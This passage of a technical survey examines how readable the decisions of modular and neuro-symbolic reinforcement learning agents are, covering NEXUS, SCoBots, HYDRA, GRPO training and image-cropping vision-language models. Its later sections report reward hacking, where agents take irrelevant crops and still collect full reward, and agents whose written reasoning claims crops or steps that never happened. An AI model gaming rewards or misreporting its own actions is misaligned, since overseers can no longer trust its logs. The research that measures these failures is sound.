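During training, a soft program of this kind is a weighted mixture of many programs, which is hard to read. Producing a readable program means choosing one structure and discarding the rest. If three structures have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, keeping the first discards 60 per cent of the mixture that produced the agent's behaviour. The numbers in the remaining structure were also tuned as part of the mixture, so it may never have had to control the agent alone.

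*DiPRL* expresses the change in expected return as

1/(1 − γ) × the average of m(Q_keep − Q_del)

where m is the share of the weight that the conversion removes, and Q_keep and Q_del are the average values of acting on the kept and deleted parts. The loss is large when the conversion deletes a lot of weight and the deleted parts were better than the kept ones.

The following average rewards come from tests comparing Qiu and Zhu's method with DiPRL. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks. DoorKey is a grid game in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The other tasks involve a running robot that jumps hurdles and the four-legged robot in the maze.

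| Task | Soft program | After conversion to a discrete program | After further training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Hurdles | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Maze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

Further training repaired the damage on DoorKey but not on the two robot tasks. DiPRL is designed to prevent this damage by making the program almost discrete during training. It adds a penalty for entropy, which measures how evenly the weight is spread over the possible structures and is zero when one structure has all of it. If entropy is no more than 0.01, keeping only the structure with the most weight removes at most about 1 per cent of the total. A strong penalty early in training can commit the agent to a poor program, so DiPRL adjusts the penalty's strength automatically.

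In the table, the discrete program still does worse than the soft one on the maze task, where DiPRL scored 220 and the soft program 363. These are averages of only three runs, and some of the results varied widely. They also conflict with Qiu and Zhu's finding that their extracted programs recovered the soft version's performance. This may be partly because the DiPRL tests replaced the blended conditions with hard yes-or-no thresholds, whereas the maze program that Qiu and Zhu printed still blends its branches. If so, much of the loss comes from requiring each `if` to choose a single branch, as readers expect it to.

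One of DiPRL's programs balances a pole on a moving cart and achieves the maximum score:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31·position − 2.1·velocity − 6.6·angle − 2.3·angular_velocity > 0:
    left
else:
    right
```

A reader can see that the cart tends to move in the direction the pole is leaning, but the exact weights are as unexplained as those in the racing program. The language also has no loops, so on a task that requires repetition, DiPRL may produce a readable program that doesn't perform very well.

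### Neural selectors with readable choices

Many systems use a neural selector and rely on the names of its options to make its choices understandable. In *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Wolf and Musolesi (2023) trained a selector to choose among four modules: a set of hand-written rules, a pretrained skill, a database of past episodes, and a new neural policy trained alongside the selector. The system either lets one module control each step (hard selection) or takes a weighted average of the action probabilities from all four (soft selection).

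Hard selection gives a simpler log, but it was much less reliable. On a larger version of DoorKey, the agent scored 0.94 with soft selection and 0.02 with hard selection. In an empty room, the agent scored 0.93 with either.

Wolf and Musolesi argue that if the modules are interpretable, the selector's weights are enough to understand the agent's actions. Their DoorKey example shows why that condition matters. The selector relies heavily on a skill called "Unlock" until the agent opens the door, then shifts weight to the new neural policy, which has no description of what it does. The weights show when the change happened, but not why the selector changed or what the agent was trying to do next.

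The rules can provide a fuller explanation. Wolf and Musolesi describe a version in which a rule such as "do not step onto lava" overrides everything else by setting the probability of the forbidden move to zero. If lava is ahead, a reader knows why the agent did not step forward, whatever the selector's weights, but the choice among the remaining moves is as hard to explain as before.

### Judging a language model's proposals

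In the systems described so far, the selector chooses from a fixed list. A language model can instead propose new instructions for each situation, and a trained selector can judge them. *HYDRA* (Ke, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to answer questions about images. Its operations are similar to ViperGPT's, but it works in rounds, so later rounds can use earlier results.

In each round, ChatGPT proposes five instructions, such as "find girls", and gives each a probability of success. A small network, the controller, receives a numerical summary of the proposals and the results so far. It has six outputs, one for each proposal and one for rejecting them all. If it rejects them, ChatGPT proposes new ones. Otherwise, the system multiplies the controller's score for each proposal by ChatGPT's probability and selects the proposal with the highest product. ChatGPT then turns the chosen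 instruction into code, the perception modules run, and the system stores a written summary of the results for the next round.

Only the controller learns by reinforcement. Its reward starts at 100 and falls slightly with each extra round. For example, a second round that does not finish the task lowers it by two points. A good final answer adds up to 100 points, and an unrelated one subtracts 100. The reward therefore encourages correct answers much more strongly than speed.

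On GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, the controller raised accuracy by an average of 4.71 percentage points across four configurations of the system, but the gain varied widely. Without the other two improvements, multiple proposals and a memory of earlier rounds, the controller raised accuracy from 37.94 to 43.71 per cent. With both, it raised accuracy only from 46.93 to 47.88 per cent, so most of its benefit seems to overlap with theirs.

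A person can read the instructions, the code and the intermediate results, but the system selects a proposal by multiplying two numbers, neither of which is explained. Suppose the controller gives two proposals scores of 0.5 and 0.3, and ChatGPT gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9. The products are 0.20 and 0.27, so the system chooses the second proposal even though the controller scored the first higher. A log could show how the system made this choice if it included both numbers for every proposal, including the rejected ones, but it would not show why either network produced its numbers.

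### Training a language model to make the calls

Developers can also train the language model itself to choose the operations. In *RC-GRPO* (2026), which deals with agents that call tools over several turns, each action is structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. The environment runs the call and returns a result, which becomes part of the text the model sees before its next call. The model therefore learns to select an operation by learning when to write its name.

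A common training method for such agents is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *Part I* (2025), an analysis of reinforcement learning for language models, traces it to the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO does not need a second network to estimate how good each situation is. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares the rewards within the group. The advantage of attempt i is

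Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts to put a heated potato on a table, and only the first succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has −0.58. Training makes the text of the successful attempt more likely and the text of the failures less likely.

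*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the basic method assigns the same advantage to every token, or fragment of text, that the model wrote in an attempt. If the successful attempt included a pointless call to visit the fridge, training reinforces that call as much as the one that picked up the potato. *SOD* (2026), which trains small tool-using models, also notes that GRPO gives only sparse rewards based on the outcome. The resulting agent may make calls that contribute nothing, so a reader of its log can't assume that every call had a purpose.

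If all four attempts succeed, every advantage is zero, and the model doesn't learn to prefer a direct solution to a roundabout one. *PlanPO* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the reward for a success by the number of turns. With a reward of 10, a ten-turn success scores 1 and a twenty-turn success scores 0.5. It applies a similar correction, with less weight, to the length of the text in each turn. Failed attempts still score zero, so the model gains nothing by giving up early. On three benchmarks, including household tasks and online shopping, this improved on GRPO by an average of 27.2 per cent. It should also produce shorter logs, although every call in an attempt still shares a single advantage for the number of turns.

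After training with either GRPO or PlanPO, a reader can inspect the calls, arguments and results, but the rule that selects the calls is spread across the language model's weights. These agents often write reasoning before each call, but that reasoning can be false even when the call is correct. Liang, He and colleagues give an example in which the agent correctly calls the operation to take a potato from the countertop, while its written reasoning treats the potato as already taken. They report that such cases are common in the attempts used for training. When such an attempt succeeds, GRPO reinforces the false statement along with the correct call. PlanPO favours shorter text, which may remove some of these statements, but its reward does not check whether the reasoning is true.

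## What can be traced from a single decision?

Someone watching a trained agent play Seaquest might ask why the submarine fired at a shark when there was a diver to pick up. How fully we can answer depends on how much of the process between screen input and joystick action is readable. In NEXUS, Emunds and colleagues made the higher-level part of this process readable and left the lower-level part to neural networks, so we can trace only the higher-level part of a decision.

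### The layers of NEXUS

NEXUS uses three layers at every time step. The first is an object-centric state, which lists the positions of the submarine, enemies and divers, along with the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. The second is a selector, which uses this list to pick one of three skills: fight enemies, rescue divers or surface. The third is the chosen skill, a neural network that estimates the value of each joystick action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

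The selector chooses a skill at every step, and the skills have no stopping conditions of their own. A "surface" entry in the action log therefore records only what the agent was pursuing at that moment.

Each skill learned from its own written reward function:

- "Fight enemies" earns 1 when the game score rises and loses 1 when the player loses a life.
- "Rescue divers" earns a reward when the count of collected divers goes up.
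- "Surface" earns 0.1 when the oxygen refills.

A reader can compare these reward functions with the names and see that they don't match perfectly. Seaquest also awards points for bringing divers to the surface, so an agent can earn some of the reward for "fight enemies" without fighting. GPT-4o, the language model that drafted the functions, had proposed rewarding a drop in the number of enemies, but that number would presumably also drop when an enemy swam off the screen.

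All three skills learn from the same experience, whichever one is active. For example, if the submarine picks up a diver while fighting, the rescue skill learns from it too. A learned selector trains on the game's score, so its values estimate future points rather than progress towards any skill's goal.

### One state, three selectors

Suppose that the oxygen level is 50, two of the six divers are on board, the nearest enemy is 30 pixels away and another diver is within reach. (These values are invented.) The published symbolic selector applies the following rules in order, with thresholds that Emunds and colleagues set by hand:

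1. If oxygen is below 10 or all divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is closer than 40 pixels, fight enemies.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight enemies.

Rule 1 does not apply, because oxygen is at 50, above the threshold of 10, and four divers are still missing. Rule 2 applies, because the enemy is 30 pixels away, within the threshold of 40, so the selector returns "fight enemies" without checking for a diver. These rules fully explain the choice of skill. They also show what the submarine would have done in some other cases. If the enemy had been 45 pixels away, it would have gone for the diver, and if oxygen had been at 9, it would have surfaced despite the enemy.

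Emunds and colleagues also list the changes they made to GPT-4o's draft, so readers can see that people chose the 40-pixel limit and reordered the priorities. Few neural policies come with a similar record of where a preference came from.

In the neuro-symbolic selector, the hybrid described earlier, the rules always allow fighting. They allow rescuing if a diver is available, and surfacing if oxygen is low or all divers are on board. In the example state, its network therefore picks between "fight enemies" and "rescue divers", while the neural selector compares all three skills.

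Suppose the network's estimates are 7.4 for fighting, 6.9 for rescuing and 8.1 for surfacing. These numbers are also invented, and in practice each selector would learn its own values.

| Selector | Skills it considers | Choice | What a reader can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | the one that the rules return | fight enemies | an enemy was within 40 pixels, and no earlier rule applied |
| Neuro-symbolic | fight, rescue | fight enemies | surfacing was not admissible; fighting had the higher value, 7.4 against 6.9 |
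| Neural | fight, rescue, surface | surface | surfacing had the highest value, 8.1 |

In the neuro-symbolic case, the rules explain why the submarine did not surface even though surfacing had the highest estimate, but not why fighting had a higher estimate than rescuing. The number 7.4 is a forecast of future points, and nothing a person can read connects it to the shark, the diver or the distance between them. A moment later the estimates might be 7.1 for fighting and 7.3 for rescuing, and the submarine would turn towards the diver under the same rules.

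Emunds and colleagues face the same problem when they describe real situations. In one, an enemy is close and a diver is available, and the selector favors fighting, "likely as the diver is near the enemy". "Likely" is appropriate because this explanation is an interpretation of the screenshot and cannot be read from the selector. In the symbolic version, a condition about a nearby enemy decided the matter. The neuro-symbolic rules have no such condition, so any effect of the enemy's distance is inside the network.

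### How often the learned value decides

The published figures allow an estimate of how much of the neuro-symbolic agent's play the rules fully explain. In Seaquest, the agent was rescuing divers in about 20 per cent of all steps, or 30 per cent of the steps in which rescuing was admissible. Rescuing was therefore admissible in about two thirds of all steps. Because fighting is always admissible, the network had a choice in at least those steps, and the rules alone determined what the agent did in no more than a third of steps.

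No condition removes fighting from the shortlist, so when the rules leave only one option, it is always "fight enemies". Even when oxygen is nearly gone and no diver is in sight, the network still chooses between surfacing and fighting. The agent surfaced in 70 per cent of the steps in which the rules allowed it. Anyone who read "surface if oxygen is low" as an instruction would be wrong in the other 30 per cent, although in some of those steps all the divers may have been on board and oxygen plentiful.

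The network's unexplained choices among admissible skills also affect how well the agent plays. When Emunds and colleagues replaced them with random choices, each held for at least 20 steps, performance fell in both Seaquest and Kangaroo, and more sharply in Seaquest.

### Below the name of the skill

Whichever selector picked "fight enemies", a second network then turns that choice into a joystick action. It might estimate 3.2 for firing and 3.0 for moving down and firing (again, invented values), so the submarine fires from where it is. A reader knows that the network learned to raise the score without losing lives, but not why it gave firing the higher estimate. If the shot misses, the reader can't tell from the trace whether the network's error involved the shark's depth, its speed or something else.

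Emunds and colleagues describe the same boundary. They claim to explain why the agent selected a skill and what that skill was trained to achieve, but not how the skill achieves it. This division is reasonable for questions about priorities, such as whether the agent puts divers before safety. It is less useful after a collision, when the cause may be a steering error within a well-chosen skill.

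### When the object list is wrong

The trace also starts only at the object list, which the main experiments supplied directly. A separate test added errors to this list. The agent received an object's previous position instead of its current one in 10 per cent of cases, and every object attribute carried random noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.

Noise of this size can change a decision near a threshold. If an enemy is really 38 pixels away along one axis, and both its position and the submarine's include the noise, the measured distance will exceed 40 pixels almost a third of the time. The symbolic selector will then send the submarine toward the diver, and its trace will record that no enemy was within 40 pixels, which is correct given the input.

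When the noise appeared only after training, every agent did significantly worse in Seaquest, although the symbolic and neuro-symbolic agents still rescued relatively many divers. In Kangaroo, every agent improved. Agents that had also trained with the noise lost little in Seaquest and little or nothing in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues' working hypothesis is that noise in Kangaroo made the agents explore more and rely less on accidental patterns.

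The test covered only mild failures. A missed object stayed on the list at its last known position, whereas a real detector might omit it, report one that isn't there, or label a diver as a shark. The test also didn't measure whether the traces remained accurate, only performance, so an agent could keep its score while more of the reasons in its log were wrong.

### Scores, goals and simplified games

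Emunds and colleagues compared NEXUS with PPO and PQN, two standard methods that train a single network to choose joystick actions, and gave all three the same kind of object list. They measured both the score and progress towards the goal stated in each game's manual, which is to rescue divers in Seaquest and to climb to a captured baby in Kangaroo. They also tested the trained agents on simplified games without enemies or other threats.

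The table shows average results. BlendRL is an earlier system that combines a neural policy with hand-written rules about individual joystick moves. Its Kangaroo figures exceed 100 per cent, presumably because the agent continued into the next level.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers | Score without enemies | Divers without enemies | Kangaroo level completed | The same without threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
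| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 4.7 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

The readable selectors did not lower the score in Seaquest, and they brought the agents closer to the goals in both games' manuals. PPO and PQN had mostly learned to shoot enemies in Seaquest and punch monkeys in Kangaroo, which earns points without rescuing anyone. In Kangaroo, the symbolic and neuro-symbolic agents scored about as much as PQN but climbed much further. The neural version of NEXUS scored nearly twice as much as either of these agents, but its results varied enormously between runs.

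The agents in the table are not strong, however. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), six pixel-based agents scored between 951 and about 123,600 on the original Atari version of Seaquest. Emunds and colleagues used object lists instead of pixels and a reimplementation of the game, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a Seaquest score of around 2,200 shows only that NEXUS is competitive with those agents in the table.

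The rules help explain the result without enemies. When no enemy is near, the symbolic selector moves on to its third rule and goes for the diver, so removing all enemies frees it to rescue divers. The neuro-symbolic selector can still choose to fight, and its network learned its values in a game full of enemies. This may be why it rescued 15 divers instead of 41. Emunds and colleagues attribute the robustness of both versions to rules that switch off unnecessary skills, but no neuro-symbolic Seaquest rule switches off fighting.

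Kangaroo fits this explanation less well, because the symbolic agent's performance fell more than the neuro-symbolic agent's when the threats disappeared. In Crafter, a more open-ended survival game, all three versions of NEXUS held steady or improved when the player no longer needed to drink. BlendRL did better than NEXUS in both simplified Atari games, although its Seaquest results varied widely. Emunds and colleagues credit BlendRL's extensive hand-written logic. That logic takes more work to produce than the NEXUS rules and does not name the goal the agent is pursuing.

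### Tracing a joystick move in Pong

BlendRL's rules apply to joystick moves, and so do those of SCoBots, or Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, which Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) presented in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each SCoBots decision passes through a chain of readable stages:

1. The object list gives each object's type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
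2. Fixed functions calculate relations from the list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree tests these values against thresholds and returns a joystick move.

In the main experiments, the object list came from the game's memory, as in NEXUS. Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network to choose moves from the relations and then fitted the tree to imitate it. The tree itself then plays the game, so each move results from the path taken through it.

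In a scene from the Skiing game, the tree returns "right" because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. This is a sensible reason, since the skier has to pass between the flags. The path for a scene in Pong, where two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, is more surprising. The tree chooses its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the position of the ball seems to play almost no part, even though the agent has to hit it.

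Delfosse and colleagues found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames, the vertical positions of the paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6 per cent. An agent could therefore use the paddle's position instead of the ball's. The paddle may even have been the better guide, because the ball flickers.

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether the strategy as a whole depended on the opponent by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots agents' scores fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary deep networks trained from pixels, which suggests that these networks had learned the same shortcut, although no one could read it in them.

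Importance maps, the usual tool for inspecting such networks, had suggested a different explanation. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that influence a network's choice, and in Pong they highlighted both paddles and the ball. A viewer would probably conclude that the agent was tracking the ball and planning a shot past the opponent. The maps may have correctly shown which objects influenced the network, but they did not show what it used each one for.

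Such maps leave much to interpretation. An earlier paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), describes a Pong agent whose map showed little attention to anything but its own paddle as the ball approached. The paper's explanation is that the ball and the opponent move predictably and need little watching. That may be right, but the map alone can't confirm it.

Neuwirth and Riley had already suspected this problem, which Delfosse and colleagues call previously unknown, in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021). They built their own version of Pong and trained agents against an opponent that always followed the ball. The agents often won, but they did no better than random play against a human or an opponent that followed the ball only part of the time. From this change in behaviour alone, Neuwirth and Riley inferred that the agents were using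 the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. The readable chain in SCoBots showed the specific quantity the agent was using, which made it easier to decide what to test and what to change.

### Correcting the strategy

To correct the agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the object list, along with some other information that Pong doesn't require, such as colours. New agents trained on the shorter list averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for the uncorrected agents and 16.4 for the deep networks, so the correction didn't lower the average score. The new agents could also play against the invisible opponent, which was almost guaranteed because hiding an object can't affect an agent that never receives its position.

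Other corrections took more trial and error. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next pair of flags, and the agents learned to stop between the flags. They then added a reward for speed, and the agents reached roughly human scores. Readable relations made these rewards easy to write, but people still had to watch how the agents responded to them.

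A path through a tree can also mislead readers about what mattered. Emunds and colleagues show a Pong tree from SCoBots that tests the ball's position in many places, so an explanation based on the paddles in one state does not describe every state. Some of the tree's tests lead to the same move whatever the result, but a trace would still list them among the reasons for that move. Another test subtracts the ball's horizontal position from the player's vertical position, which has no obvious meaning in the game.

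An agent can still learn a shortcut when the chain behind its decision is readable. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, point out that describing the game as objects leaves the correlation between paddle and ball intact. Their own method, which extracts a game's rules as equations, picked up the same correlation. It linked the opponent's movement to the ball's vertical speed, because that equation was simpler than the real rule and nearly always fitted. They propose having the method change the ball's speed and check whether the opponent's movement changes directly with it.

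Blüml and colleagues later repeated the Pong test with a wider range of agents and an opponent that stands still while the ball approaches the agent. A PPO agent's average score fell from 18 points in the normal game to −15, while an IMPALA agent's fell only from 9 to 6, so agents often learn the shortcut, but not always. Across 15 modified games, most of them simpler than the originals, people improved in 13. The SCoBots agents lost less than 30 per cent of their performance in nine, which was better than the pixel-based agents, but they still failed badly after many gameplay changes and scored zero in Seaquest without enemies.

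## Do the operations do what their names say, and does the agent use their results?

In their main experiments, Delfosse and colleagues and Emunds and colleagues took their object lists from the games themselves, so an entry labelled "ball" always referred to the ball. Neural networks that read a screen or a camera image offer no such guarantee. Suppose a log shows that `find("dogs")` returned two boxes and that the agent then answered "two". The entry could mislead a reader in three ways:

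- The module does a different job from the one in its name. It may have learned to find only black dogs.
- The module does its job but makes a mistake. It looks for dogs and misses one behind a sofa.
- The agent doesn't use the result. It answers from its first look at the photograph and would have said "two" whatever the module returned.

The log looks the same whether a module is misnamed, inaccurate or ignored by the agent, but the fixes differ. A misnamed module needs different training, and an inaccurate one needs better perception. If the agent ignores a module's results, improving the module won't help.

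### Modules that learn a different job

Module names can be misleading in neural module networks, forerunners of ViperGPT whose modules were all trained together. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* by checking each module's output as well as the final answer. One of their tasks came from NLVR2, a dataset of image pairs with sentences that are true or false. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, filters for the black ones and compares the two counts. In one example, the network correctly answered "false", but `find` had missed a dog because it was already doing some of the filtering.

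During training, the network received feedback only on its final answer, so a module was not penalised for doing something other than the operation it was named after, as long as the answer was correct.

To judge the modules, experts drew the correct boxes for each step in 536 examples. Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct program for each example, so that mistakes in translating the sentence would not lower the modules' scores. A module's box counted as correct if its overlap with a hand-drawn box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of chosen boxes that were correct with the share of hand-drawn boxes that the module found. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules could choose only among boxes that a separate detector proposed.

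| Version of the network | Correct answers | F1, all modules | F1, `find` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Restricted counter | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Restricted counter, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Restricted counter, modules pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Restricted counter with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

A similar network without modules answered 71.7 per cent of questions correctly. The version with the flexible counter was almost as accurate, although its intermediate outputs bore little relation to their names.

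The flexible counter could see the image features, so it could count dogs regardless of what `find` returned. In one case, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, and the counter still produced the correct answer, three. The restricted counter saw only the probabilities and how the boxes overlapped, so a wrong count caused training to adjust `find`.

Hiding words solved a different problem, which was that the underlying language model mixes information between the words of a sentence. The word "llamas" reached `find` with information from "eating" mixed in, and the module selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. Subramanian and colleagues pretrained `find` and `filter` on questions from another dataset in which the correct boxes were known.

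Together, these changes lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points compared with the flexible counter, and the modules still scored only about half the possible maximum. The score for `relocate`, which often deals with small things such as a tongue, fell from 0.27 to 0.21.

A module can have a low F1 score even if it has learned the job its name describes. In one version, `find` averaged 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins, which are rare in the data and may be hard to recognise. The rise from 0.12 to 0.31 for `find` is better evidence of a misleading name, because only the counter had changed.

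Subramanian and colleagues also tested networks that answer questions about text, using 215 annotated examples. Training the modules on some of the correct intermediate results reduced their error from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the final answers, so making modules more faithful doesn't always reduce accuracy. However, adding a module that outputs the answer directly improved the final score from 60.8 to 63.5 but raised the error from 6.9 to 9.5. Such a module hides intermediate steps, as ViperGPT's general `simple_query` operation does, and when the whole network is trained together, it also takes training away from the more specific modules.

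### What freezing a module can and cannot do

Newer interfaces often use frozen perception modules, such as a pretrained detector whose weights stay fixed while the selector learns. Training on the task reward can then affect when the agent calls `find`, but not what `find` returns for a given image and phrase, such as "dog".

Training the selector also leaves the detector's mistakes in place. A detector that misses dogs behind sofas will keep missing them, although the selector may learn to work around the gap. A selector can also learn to use a correctly named result for an unexpected purpose. In Pong, the SCoBots agents used the position of the opponent's paddle in place of the ball's position.

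*Visual Programming* (2022), which describes a system similar to ViperGPT, shows how much frozen modules can limit performance. It reports a manual check of about 100 examples for each task. On the task with pairs of images, a better module for answering questions about pictures could have improved performance by up to 24 per cent. On the GQA benchmark, incorrect programs were the largest source of error and affected 16 per cent of the examples.

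The main source of errors varies between systems. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *VDebugger*, attributed 58 per cent of the errors in generated visual programs to the logic of the program, whereas Tziafas and Kasaei traced most of their robot's failures to perception and grasping. Reading the code would have exposed many of the errors in the visual programs but few of the robot's failures.

### Correct names, wrong values

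Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, tested SCoBots with an object list taken from the screen instead of the game's memory. A network learned to locate objects without labelled examples, a clustering step sorted them into types, and a tracker linked them across frames. The researchers trained a neural policy to play from relations computed from these objects, then converted the policy into if-then rules.

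The table gives average scores over five episodes, for the settings in which rules with learned objects did best.

| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy, perfect object list | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Neural policy, learned objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, perfect object list | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, learned objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary network, trained from pixels | 16.4 | 90.3 |

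In Pong, learned perception lowered the rules' score by less than a point, but this result depended on a shortened list of relations. With the full list, the rules scored 4.8 with perfect perception and −7.6 with learned perception. In Boxing, learned perception lowered the rules' score by 39 points.

The detector's accuracy does not explain this difference, since it did best in Boxing and often missed the ball in Pong. The Pong agent may lose little when the detector misses the ball because it can take the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle. Small errors in position may matter more in Boxing, where a punch has to land.

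Grandien and colleagues tested only the detection step in Skiing. On average, it identified about four out of five objects correctly, and labelled many trees as the player. A rule that steers by the distance between the player and the left flag could then use the distance between a tree and the flag, and a person reading the rule and the number would not see the mistake.

Missing objects are also easy to overlook. When the detector misses an object, the system fills its place in the list of relations with zeros. A reader who sees a distance of zero can't tell from that number whether two objects are touching or one went undetected.

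Grandien and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate in a modular design. The earlier program that counts the sodas in front of the white book, for example, relies on five perception steps before it counts. If each of them is correct 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are correct in

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77 per cent of cases. With steps that are 90 per cent reliable, the figure falls to 59 per cent. For the whole chain to be correct 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to be about 99 per cent reliable.

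Errors are often not independent. Bad light can spoil several steps in the same image, so the errors fall in fewer images and more chains are fully correct than the calculation predicts. Errors can also cancel out. If the last filter misses a soda and wrongly includes a jar, the count is still correct, so a system's final answers can be more accurate than its logs.

### Correct answers with irrelevant calls

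An agent can also reach a correct answer without using the result of the operation it called. Researchers have studied this mainly in vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning to zoom in on images. The model specifies a rectangle, and the operation returns an enlarged crop of that area. These models answer questions instead of acting in an environment, but they do decide when to call an operation and what to do with its result.

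*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs. Only 57 per cent of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43 per cent of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a crop that contained the target. The agents could still get the others right because they had the full photograph and could sometimes guess from the answer options.

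Another model, GPT-4o, judged the crops. It received the question and one crop at a time, without the agent's reasoning, and decided whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. If the agent made several crops, only one had to pass. For a question about the positions of two objects, a crop showing either of them passed. This is a lenient test, so a pass doesn't mean the crop contained enough evidence to answer the question.

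Hou and colleagues also tested an agent called Thyme, which called visual tools in fewer than 10 per cent of its attempts. It often wrote as if it had a cropped image when it had never run the crop. A person would notice the missing call from the action log but not from the written reasoning alone.

Hou and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The usual rewards depend on the final answer and sometimes on whether the agent called a tool, but not on what the call returned. An agent can collect the full reward by cropping any region and answering correctly from the whole photograph. Rewards are also sparse. An early attempt at a hard question may include a useful crop and still earn nothing because the answer is wrong.

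Their own agent, CodeV, writes its image operations as Python code and learns from a reward with two parts:

R = λ_acc × r_acc + λ_tool × r_tool

r_acc measures whether the answer is correct, and r_tool is the average score of the tool outputs. A judge model scores each output by whether it provides useful evidence for the question. The judge isn't given the agent's code or reasoning, so the agent can't earn this reward by describing a bad crop persuasively. The weight λ_tool is smaller than λ_acc, so correctness remains the main goal. Training then compares attempts within a group, as in GRPO.

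On V*, CodeV and DeepEyes both answered 84.8 per cent of questions correctly, but CodeV gave a correct answer with a relevant crop for 68.0 per cent of all questions, compared with 49.7 per cent for DeepEyes. CodeV also had different training data and a different interface, which may explain part of its advantage. On HR-Bench 8K, which has much larger images, CodeV answered 71.3 per cent of questions correctly but gave a correct answer with a relevant crop for only 13.3 per cent of all questions.

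The reward on tool outputs also helped accuracy. The same partly trained model averaged 67.5 per cent on perception benchmarks after further training with a reward for correct answers alone, and 69.7 per cent after training with the full reward. When rewarded only for correct answers, the agent gradually stopped using images in its reasoning.

### Letting the agent judge its own crops

In CodeV, the judge's verdict affects only training. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also gives the verdict to the agent while it works. The same model answers the question and judges each crop. If it judges a crop unhelpful, the system discards the image and returns only the verdict and a reason, so that the agent can try again. The tool reward is the share of calls that ran successfully and produced a helpful image.

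Discarding bad crops automatically makes the remaining ones look better, so the researchers also counted the crops that the agent had judged unhelpful. On HR-Bench 8K, 53.1 per cent of the correct answers that involved a crop then had a helpful one. Without the verdicts in the agent's context, the figure was 15.7 per cent. Without the reward for helpful calls, it was 9.8 per cent, and without either, 4.6 per cent. (These percentages leave out answers given without a crop, and a different model judged them, so they are not comparable with CodeV's.)

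The verdicts add readable text to the log, but the reasons in them are somewhat suspect. The first stage of training used existing examples with one or two calls. The researchers labelled a single call as helpful; where there were two, they labelled the first as unhelpful and the second as helpful. They then gave a larger model each label and told it to write a suitable reason without mentioning that it had been given the label. FaithEyes therefore learned to write reasons from examples in which the larger model had fitted the reason to a verdict already chosen.

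### Gains that make sense to people

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, to crop and zoom. They collected the questions each model answered incorrectly without the tool but correctly after calling it. Two doctoral students and the model Gemini 3 Pro judged whether the crop had helped in a way a person would recognise, such as isolating the target. A case counted only if the human and AI judgements were both positive.

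For Qwen3-VL, 174 of 187 cases passed (93.0 per cent). For Qwen2.5-VL, which had no experience with the tool before this training, 52 of 82 passed (63.4 per cent).

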